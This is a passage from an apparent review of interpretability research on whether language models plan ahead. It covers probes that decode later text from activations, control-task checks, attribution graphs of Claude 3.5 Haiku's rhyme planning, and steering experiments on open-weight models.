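Each graph had two correct paths, which allowed a test of what the researchers call branch awareness. For problems the model solved, they compared the prompt code's information about the correct path it did not write with its information about a decoy that never reaches the goal. They ran this for models trained on the next token only and for models trained to predict two tokens at once:

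| Path and training | Whole path correct | Information about the other correct path, relative to the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Two intermediate nodes, next-token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Two intermediate nodes, multi-token | 88% | 6.29 |
| Four intermediate nodes, next-token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Four intermediate nodes, multi-token | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above one, so the activations distinguish the unused correct path from the decoy. Multi-token training raised accuracy considerably on the longer paths and spread the information a little more evenly over the steps. It did slightly worse on the shorter paths and barely extended the horizon on the grammar. The task made much more difference than the training method. But these experiments did not alter the activations, and the unused path ends next to node 2 in the prompt while the decoy does not. That position alone could explain some of the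 difference in activations, even if the model traced neither path.

### Three readings of a decodable future

Sion sets out three explanations for such a signal. The activation may encode how the environment is connected, like a map, without the network having traced a particular route. The network may have worked out at that moment where the route leads. Or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the route from other information in the activation. More than one explanation can be true, and high decoding accuracy does not distinguish them. The swaps between trees are good evidence that the network computed the route on the spot, because they tracked that computation layer by layer, while the path-finding ratios are compatible with a map.

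Sion tested Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, a model trained on general text, without training it further. Each prompt described a graph in which action A or B leads through several states to a reward, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better action. Sion tested whether a probe applied just before the answer could identify a state on the branch the model did not choose. An early version of the task used the last state on that branch, until a check of 300 pilot graphs found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so it could be identified without looking inside the model.

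In the main test, the probe instead had to identify the second state on the unchosen branch, in both graphs of a related pair. It succeeded for 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, reached 19.5%. The failure was at least partly due to the probe, which represented each candidate state by a fixed vector for its label. With those vectors, it couldn't even identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action.

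A new probe, using vectors taken from where each label appears in the prompt, succeeded on about 69% of pairs. But there were only two possible states at that depth, one on each branch, so a control could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other. This control scored 82%, so the probe's success was not evidence that the network represented the unchosen branch separately.

The last design ruled out this shortcut. The unchosen branch now split in two, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and Sion swapped them between paired graphs. The vectors for the two candidates stayed the same, so a decoder relying on those and the model's choice could not beat 50%. The probe scored 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance. Insensitivity alone does not explain this result, because the same method identified the first state on the chosen branch 88.6% of the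 time from twelve candidates, and the chosen continuation 75.6% of the time. When the swapped rules came before the candidate labels in the prompt, accuracy on the unchosen continuation rose to 70.3%. This experiment was exploratory, had no sealed test set, and used one kind of probe on one model.

Gemma was not trained specifically on these graphs, whereas the path-finding models were trained on 16 million examples of each task and the Sokoban agent on 250 million moves. Such training strongly favors machinery for one kind of plan, and a model trained on general text may not develop it. The limit of L − 1 steps doesn't transfer directly either. A production model has many more layers, but it may not use one per step, and it also needs those layers for other computations. Much ordinary prose may also resemble the grammar task more than the path-finding one, with the next word depending mainly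 on nearby words. And because no solver can compute the right continuation of a paragraph, researchers studying general text have to treat whatever comes next in the text as the correct answer.

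## Probes that read later text from earlier activations

Once a model has continued an ordinary piece of text, researchers can check whether an earlier activation predicted the continuation. Of the main studies of this kind, one predicts the next few tokens, another predicts the next paragraph, and a third predicts properties of a whole response before the model has written any of it.

### The next few tokens

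In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took single activations from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, as it processed passages from its training data. From each activation they tried to recover the next token and the three after it. For example, in the text "Madison Square Garden is located in", where the next token is "New", they asked whether the activation at "in" already contains "York".

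They read the activations in two ways. The first was a linear map, trained on 100,000 activations to predict either the later token or the final-layer activation that would produce it. For the second, they ran GPT-J itself on a generic prompt such as "Please, tell me something about", replaced the activation at its last token with the one from "in", and let the model continue. Handwritten prompts did worse than the linear maps on the middle layers, so the researchers also trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors that need not match real words.

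On 1,000 test tokens, the trained prompt identified the token after next more than 48% of the time. The linear maps reached about 25% at layer 14, where the trained prompt did best. A baseline built from counts of which token follows which in 900,000 documents scored 20.1%. Accuracy barely fell for tokens further ahead, and the best result for the furthest token was still 46.9%.

That curve is flat in large part because, for every token beyond the next one, the prompt-based reader also received the true tokens in between. When it had to predict "City", its input already included "New York", a phrase GPT-J can complete without the transplanted activation. GPT-J reading the same tokens without the transplant would be a fairer baseline than word-pair counts, which are a far weaker predictor. The linear maps did not receive the intervening tokens, and they beat the counts by only about five points.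 Pal and colleagues also kept only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

The trained prompt worked best on activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. So it probably relied on something other than the model's finished prediction of the next token. That could have been a representation of "York", or only a record that the passage is about Madison Square Garden, which would be enough to predict "York" after "New".

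Individual words seem hard to read much further ahead. When Ma and Rui tried linear probes on ordinary text, accuracy dropped steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

### The next paragraph

Probes may be able to read the subject of later text even when they can't read its exact words. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write a million texts, containing about ten million paragraphs, and examined the activations at the paragraph breaks.

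Their first method puts the activations from a break into a copy of the model whose prompt contains nothing but a break, and lets that copy write up to 128 tokens. It needs no training. The second trains a linear map on 100,000 examples to turn the activations into a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate network called SONAR converts back into text. The researchers scored the results for similarity to the paragraph the model had really written, and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge how well the subject and the details matched:

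| Source of the text | Similarity (1 = identical) | Same or related subject | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Activations placed in a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Model given all the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also gave the blank-prompt model the opening tokens of the real paragraph. Five tokens brought the similarity to 0.50, about the same as using the activations at the break. On subject alone, the linear map scored higher than the model given ten tokens, which scored 51%. The linear map was much worse at details. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, it produced one about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the first method produced a template with blanks for the year, date and place.

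The same approach did worse on whole documents. A linear map predicted an outline of the coming text from the activations at the end of the prompt. The outline matched the text's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but its details overlapped even minimally in only 24%. For one text about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the predicted outline was about "small-scale dinosaurs".

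Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of unrelated topics. They inserted activations from single tokens around the paragraph break into blank prompts and compared the text the model generated with the second paragraph. Similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. When they replaced a token five places before the real break with an artificial break, similarity there was 0.45, although results varied a lot between cases. The model seems to retrieve the next topic when it reaches a break, with little sign that it represents the topic throughout the preceding paragraph. Earlier storage is unnecessary because attention can retrieve the topic from the prompt at any time.

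### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six properties of a response from activations at the end of the prompt:

- how many tokens the response would have
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take
- which of four animals the model would introduce into a story
- which of five options it would choose after explaining its reasoning
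- whether its answer to an exam question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The experiments used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base versions, which had no chat training. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animals, 20% for the options and 50% for the last two. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal test on newer models. The probes reached an F1 score of nearly 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but less than 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

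Probes trained on one dataset, such as school arithmetic, still worked on another, such as competition mathematics, but less accurately. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. The chat models' estimates correlated slightly better, but still much less than the probes' predictions did. The researchers conclude that the activations contain more planning information than the models can report.

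The scores are harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues added examples by cutting responses off a few tokens before the key information and taking activations at the cut. In one story the model wrote "a chatty parrot", and an activation at "chatty" may predict "parrot" only because it is the next word. That would not show what the model had prepared when it finished reading the prompt. For mathematical solutions, the label was the number of steps remaining, which a probe could partly infer from how far into the solution the cut came.

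### What a reader of the prompt could guess

Dong and colleagues treat any probe that predicts a property better than chance as evidence of planning, and Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as being able to decode later content from earlier activations. By either standard, Hanna and Ameisen's hypothetical model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would count as planning.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the later text can be predicted from the prompt alone. One of the prompts in Dong and colleagues' length test, "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", plainly invites a long answer. A story that opens in a garden is more likely to include some animals than others. Whether a model will answer an exam question correctly depends partly on how hard the question is. This is true in other datasets too, so a probe's success on a second dataset doesn't rule out this explanation.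 The prompts used to generate the *ParaScopes* texts included a title and a rough list of topics, so activations that encode little more than the prompt would be enough for a good match on subject.

To test this explanation, researchers can train a second predictor on the prompt text alone. It should be a simple one, such as a classifier that counts words, because activations are computed from the prompt and a powerful enough predictor could in principle always match the probe. If the probe does much better than the simple predictor, the network has done some of the computation needed to predict the later text from the prompt. If the two do equally well, the activation may hold only a record of the prompt. None of the three studies made quite this comparison. The closest is Pal and colleagues' baseline of word-pair counts, which their linear maps beat by only a small margin.

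*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much comparing a probe with text-only predictors can matter. It uses a probe to predict, among other things, whether a model will answer a question correctly, which is close to Dong and colleagues' fifth property. The probe beat the best text-only predictor by at most about 3 points, no more than the variation between test splits, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. It had a clearer advantage in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, beating a classifier based on weighted word counts by 7.4 points overall and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended. These gains were about four times the variation between splits. The difference makes sense, because refusal depends on the model itself, while correctness also depends on outside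 facts. But a refusal often shows in the first few words of a response, so predicting one may require looking only a short way ahead.

A harder test uses prompts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with probes for the abilities a request calls for, rather than for planning. On 220 deceptive requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified all three aspects of the request correctly 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only methods. The same design could work for planning, using story openings that would lead a word-counting method to predict one animal while the model goes on to write about another.

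### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe may also score highly because it has learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure of this, called selectivity, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising which word had which. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

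A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was much better at learning the control's arbitrary labels, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

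Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). So the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one that represents the property best. The same caution applies to Dong and colleagues' finding that length is easiest to read in the middle layers and the choice of animal in later ones.

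None of the three teams trained their probes on random labels. Dong and colleagues tried hidden layers of up to 1,024 units, about the size of the unselective probe, but performance levelled off at 128 units or fewer, so memorisation is less of a concern there. It is more of a concern for Pal and colleagues' trained prompt, because that method can use all of GPT-J's knowledge of English to complete a phrase.

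*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for looking little like language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a random task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain information that helps predict random labels.

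Memorising words may not be the main shortcut for probes of later text, because position in the response can be just as informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to control for position. Its probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run, and earlier activations succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe can't beat it using position alone. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The same check would be useful for Dong and colleagues' mixture of cut-off points.

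### Information that later text does not depend on

A probe that passes both checks still shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one remedy from earlier work by Elazar and colleagues. They used a probe to find the direction in the activations that carries a property, deleted that direction, and measured how the model's performance changed. In the animal test, this would mean deleting the direction for "owl" at the end of the prompt and checking whether an owl still appears in the story.

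After repeating the animal probes, Hanna and Ameisen used what the probes had found to change the model's activations, trying to switch its animal to the one it had written for a different prompt. This worked in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, including Qwen3-8B, where the probe had predicted the animal fairly well. As with a failed patch, this doesn't rule out a plan. The probe may also have found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses.

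Even information that the model uses may serve only its current prediction, as in the breadcrumbs explanation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which decodes future events in stories, acknowledges this possibility and tests separately whether steering changes which events the model writes. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) predicts from a model's activations whether its next action will need stored information. It compares the result with predictions from the visible text and metadata, and claims only that the activations are predictive. Such a signal can be useful for monitoring even if it does not help produce the action.

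## The rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for, such as the animal in a story or the length of a response. An attribution graph traces a word the model wrote back through the features that led to it, so it can reveal something nobody was looking for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. In one case, the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, they expected to find that Haiku improvised the rhyme, but the graph suggested that Haiku planned it in advance.

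### A readable stand-in for part of the network

A typical neuron, an individual unit inside a network's feed-forward blocks (also called MLP layers), responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. To trace Haiku's computation, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any one time.

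Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the details. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If it finds a strong enough match, it becomes active and adds a vector of its own to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later layer. The transcoder's version of the output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

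ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ W(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors those features write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real block's output, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the explanation short. The largest transcoder for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking for what the passages have in common.

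The transcoder copies Haiku imperfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which are fixed corrections equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They keep Haiku's attention heads, but fix the weight each head gives to each position at the value recorded when Haiku read the prompt.

With these two additions, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. The additions guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the stand-in reaches the output in the same way Haiku does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which equals a curve at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

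### From active features to a graph

Once the attention weights are constants (the researchers also fix the network's normalisation steps), the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and for an edge from feature s to feature t its size is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for words rhyming with "it" has an activation of 4, and its connection to a "rabbit" feature has a strength of 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the input of the "rabbit" feature. If everything else contributes 1, the rhyme accounts for two thirds of the input. Error nodes can contribute too, but they have no incoming edges, so the trail stops when it reaches one.

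Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which parts to keep, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output through all routes, direct and indirect:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In this sum, A is the table of edge sizes with the signs removed, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three steps, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand, name each group, and draw it as one box, such as the box labelled "rabbit" in the published diagram.

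A graph made from a stand-in is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers finish by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppress a group of features, usually by setting each one to a negative multiple of its original activation, or inject a group of features found on another prompt. They apply the change up to a chosen layer, hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to that point, and let the later layers respond.

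Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before they measured the effects. Some effects were guaranteed, because a direct connection between two features below the chosen layer has to behave as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the text Haiku writes, which the procedure does not guarantee.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

Haiku completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit". If Haiku had improvised, they expected features for the rhyme and for the meaning to both raise the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

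An important part of the graph was at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features active at "it" activated features for words with a similar final sound. At the line break, those activated features for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

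Lindsey and colleagues label the features for the final sound "eet/it/et", a category that includes many words that don't rhyme with "grab it". Other features in the full graph promote words that contain the "ab" sound of "grab", and the two kinds together narrow the choice. In a later review of the method with researchers from other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar mixture in other models. When a model has to rhyme with "bent", the active features include ones for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as a dedicated "-ent" feature. They leave open whether models combine several rough rules or whether the transcoder splits one precise representation into pieces.

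The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. This is unusual, since Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens. But they also found other cases in which Haiku stores information at line breaks and punctuation. Features for a harmful request, for example, are often active at the line break after the user's message.

To test whether the position mattered, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected the "green" feature at one token at a time, then measured the probability of "green" and other final words. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. The "green" feature came from another poem, and in ordinary text it is active on the word "green" itself, even when misspelled. So the model represents a planned word with the same feature it usually uses for that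 word, active before the word has appeared.

Intervening at the end of the line had no effect, which suggests that later attention heads read the word from the line break in particular. If the intervention had worked only at the end of the line, the result would have been compatible with improvisation. The conclusion about the line break depends partly on the intervention's settings, though. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try interventions over several ranges of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. If the settings for the couplet were the best ones for the line break, intervening at other positions might have had an effect with different settings.

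Planning may not have been the only process at work, and the graph doesn't rule out that some of the support for "rabbit" arose at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes to the output on almost every prompt they studied. They also found a feature in the last layers that becomes active just before "rabbit" and makes it less likely. They suspect that such features adjust the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

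### How the planned word affects the words before it

The evidence so far concerns only the last word. To find out whether the plan also affected the words leading up to it, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, tracing back from "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in this graph, and they promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a".

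When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to wording that suited "habit". They then had Haiku write the whole line from scratch under each intervention, taking 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word appeared. Haiku restructured the line to fit the new ending.

Haiku thus behaved like the imagined network that weighs possible endings, rather than the one that has only learned how often "like" follows "hunger was". The results on this couplet also fit both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, since the representation affects both the final word and the words that prepare for it.

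Lindsey and colleagues take the two candidates as further evidence of planning, because the model is not just predicting a single future output. This is weaker evidence than the interventions provide, because representing several possible endings also helps a model predict the next word.

How Haiku selects one of the candidate words is less clear. Several can be active together, and suppressing the leading one lets another take its place. Lindsey and colleagues point out that having a separate feature or group of features for each option could not represent more complex plans unless features can also combine. They leave open how features might do so.

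### What the graphs leave out

These graphs explain attention least, although later positions get a plan from the line break through attention. The graph shows that information about "rabbit" moved from the line break to the last position. It doesn't show why attention heads at the last position read from the line break, because the method takes their attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap makes the graph almost useless in some other cases, such as multiple-choice questions. There, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it looked at option B, but not how it knew B was right.

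Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a partial remedy. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the activation at the position doing the reading, q, and the activation at the position it reads, k. If each is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = qᵀWk = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀWkⱼ

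(The sum also contains terms for errors and constants, and W is a matrix belonging to the head.) In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, this calculation showed that the heads retrieving "Sally" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. In the couplet, it could show whether heads attend to the line break because the line is about to end, or because "like a starving" matches "rabbit". The method explains each position's score better than it explains the final weights, because positions compete for a head's attention.

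The stand-in may also work differently from Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch in a smaller research model with 18 layers by making the same change in the model and its stand-in. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A separate test on 20 prompts compared one feature's influence on another, as estimated by the graph, with the actual effect on the second feature of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to what matters but can be wrong about a particular link.

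Some of the differences come from the design that makes the graphs readable. Because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, it may replace a long series of steps in the original model. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but it hides any back-and-forth between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" in the original model.

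The evidence that the line break can control the couplet's ending doesn't depend on the stand-in being faithful, because the interventions changed what the real Haiku wrote. The account of the steps in between, from sound to candidate to "say rabbit", depends on it much more. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they would have no node for another rhyme that Haiku suppressed before it became active.

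### The strength of the interventions

Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often made little difference to the output, so they frequently had to use negative multiples of the original activation. When they injected a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally is.

One likely reason is that the chosen features carry only part of the representation. Other features, or the error nodes, may carry the rest, so removing the labelled part would leave much of the plan in place. The network can also compensate for a change. When Kamath and colleagues changed what the heads in the "Aunt Sally" example attended to, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to the right position. Holding the other heads' weights fixed cut the number needed by more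 than half.

If the labelled features capture only part of the plan, suppressing them strongly may be a reasonable way to remove all of it. But setting a feature to a negative multiple of its activation also pushes the network into a state where "rabbit" has less support than if the feature had never been active, and that state may rarely or never occur in normal use. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" therefore shows that Haiku's line responds to this representation, but gives a poor estimate of how much the original line depended on it.

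### "Rabbit" and "green" in 25 other poems

To test whether the result held beyond a single couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" and "green" features at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received both words, that is 35 of 50 lines, with an uncertainty of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The researchers may have counted close synonyms, because one line they print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

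The new lines usually lead up to the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku's second line ended in "peaceful night" when nothing was injected. With "green" injected, the scene moved to a meadow, and with "rabbit" injected, the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". Injecting "rabbit" also changed a line about a reader's bookshelves to include pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". If the injection had only made the word more likely at the end of the line, it would not explain why the line mentions hopping before "rabbit".

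The results also suggest that the injected vector does more than change the topic. If it only made Haiku write about rabbits, the word could appear anywhere in the line, but in most cases it came at the end. The "hare" line is weak evidence that the injected feature can convey a meaning without fixing the exact word, which would make it a less specific plan than its label implies.

Most of the injected words don't rhyme. "Rabbit" doesn't rhyme with "light", and "green" doesn't rhyme with "fall". In an ordinary couplet, the sound of the first line helps select the candidates at the line break, and the candidates then influence the second line. Injecting a word skips the selection and tests only the word's influence on the second line. The evidence for the selection comes from the graph of the "grab it" couplet and the experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues changed the rhyme scheme there.

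### Why the 70% is not a rate of planning

The 25 poems are good evidence that what Haiku represents at the line break can control how the next line ends. The researchers chose a word and injected its representation there without changing the prompt, and most lines ended in that word. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation, because a word like "rabbit" would seldom end a line about bookshelves without the injection. Since the injection supplied only the word, Haiku must already have had some way of using a word represented at the line break to shape the rest of the line.

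But the experiment measures how often a line ends in a word after researchers have placed a strong representation of it at the line break, not how often Haiku forms such a representation by itself. Suppose two models have the same mechanism for reading a word from the line break and writing towards it, but one places a rhyme word there in nine poems out of ten and the other in only one out of ten, improvising the rest. Injecting "rabbit" could succeed in 70% of cases in both models, because the researchers supply the representation that the second model rarely forms by itself.

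The 30% failure rate provides equally little evidence of how often Haiku improvises. In the failed cases, the injection may have been too weak, or a rhyme word that Haiku had already represented may have overridden the injected one. An injection could therefore fail because Haiku had a strong plan of its own.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words it plans. The second explanation is plausible even though the transcoder has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, since each "say during" feature covered only some contexts. A search for planned words could miss them in the same way.

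The count of about half could also overestimate how often the model plans. An active "rabbit" feature, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the line depends on it. Checking that requires intervening on each poem, preferably by removing the representation without pushing it far beyond its normal range.

The examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is. The later review with other laboratories calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because each records one run, not a general procedure. It lists the circumstances in which models form plans as an open question.

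In its public summary of the research, Anthropic claimed more broadly that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the carrot couplet, the planned word comes seven words after the line break. The experiments support the claim that Haiku plans that far ahead in some of its verse, but they don't establish that it does so in every poem or in other kinds of writing.

To estimate how often a model plans unaided, researchers would need to choose a sample of poems without looking at their graphs, and to remove or swap the representations the model formed by itself. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have turned to open models. They have been helped by tools such as those in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and by the simpler tests that Maar and colleagues designed to run on many models.

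## Testing rhyme planning in open-weight models

In 2026, two teams published tests of rhyme planning in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that appears in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found only one, Gemma-3-27B, that depends on rhyme information stored at the line break. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams changed different tokens.

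### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma2 and Gemma3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. For nearly every model, they tested both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. In each family, they used 85 lines to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

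The researchers arranged the families into 20 pairs and steered each model from the first rhyme in a pair towards the second, sampling 1,000 couplets per pair. They built each vector as in the "sick" and "pain" example and added it either at the line break or at the last word of the first line, the cue word that the second line must rhyme with. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best.

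Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. For example, given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words that rhyme with "night" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

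Keeping only the best layer and position inflates these results a little. Jacopin reran the steering on three models with a fixed layer, about 80% of the way through the network, and got mixed results. Steering cut Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, but weaker steering raised Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points. Jacopin also points out that the vectors' lengths vary about tenfold between models, so the same multiplier may disturb some models much more than others. But Maar and colleagues found that steering at the cue word usually works best in the lower layers, so a test at a fixed late layer is only weak evidence about their main result.

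### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

The new rhyme shows only that the steered activation can influence the last word. To test whether the earlier words had also changed to fit the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test, in which the model regenerates the last word of the second line without the first line in its context. After "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, any preference for words like "trick" must come from the second line itself.

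Because some rhyme families are common endings in any verse, the researchers set the chance level at the average rate at which the regenerated word fell into one of the other families. In every model, the regenerated word for unsteered lines matched the line's own rhyme family more often than chance. For steered lines, it matched the new rhyme family about as often, so steering had changed the words leading up to the last one as well as the last word itself.

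Part of the score for unsteered lines could come from the poem's subject. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about stars or the moon may end in "light" even if the model has not planned a rhyme. The chance level does not correct for this. Steered lines are better evidence because the first line keeps its original subject, which does not particularly favor the new rhyme. The steering vector may carry some meanings typical of the new family's words, but averaging over 85 lines should remove much of what is specific to any one line.

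A model could also score well on the test by starting to prepare the rhyme only three or four words before the end of the line, because a phrase like "Bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Maar and colleagues therefore also compared next-word probabilities with and without steering at every point in the line. In one Gemma3 27B example, steering changed the most likely word immediately after "Now", the first word of the line. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally showed more such changes, but model size had much less effect on how early in the line the changes began.

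The regeneration results support the strongest of the three claims about planning, that the upcoming rhyme shapes the words before it. They don't show where the model stores information about the rhyme, or whether it has already selected a particular word.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that bring the rhyme into the second line. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break in layer 27. In four couplets, they examined a point near the middle of the second line where steering had strongly changed the prediction. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second had reached "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, the model was more likely to continue with "every", leading to "every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it was more likely to continue with "sun",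 leading to "sun and rain".

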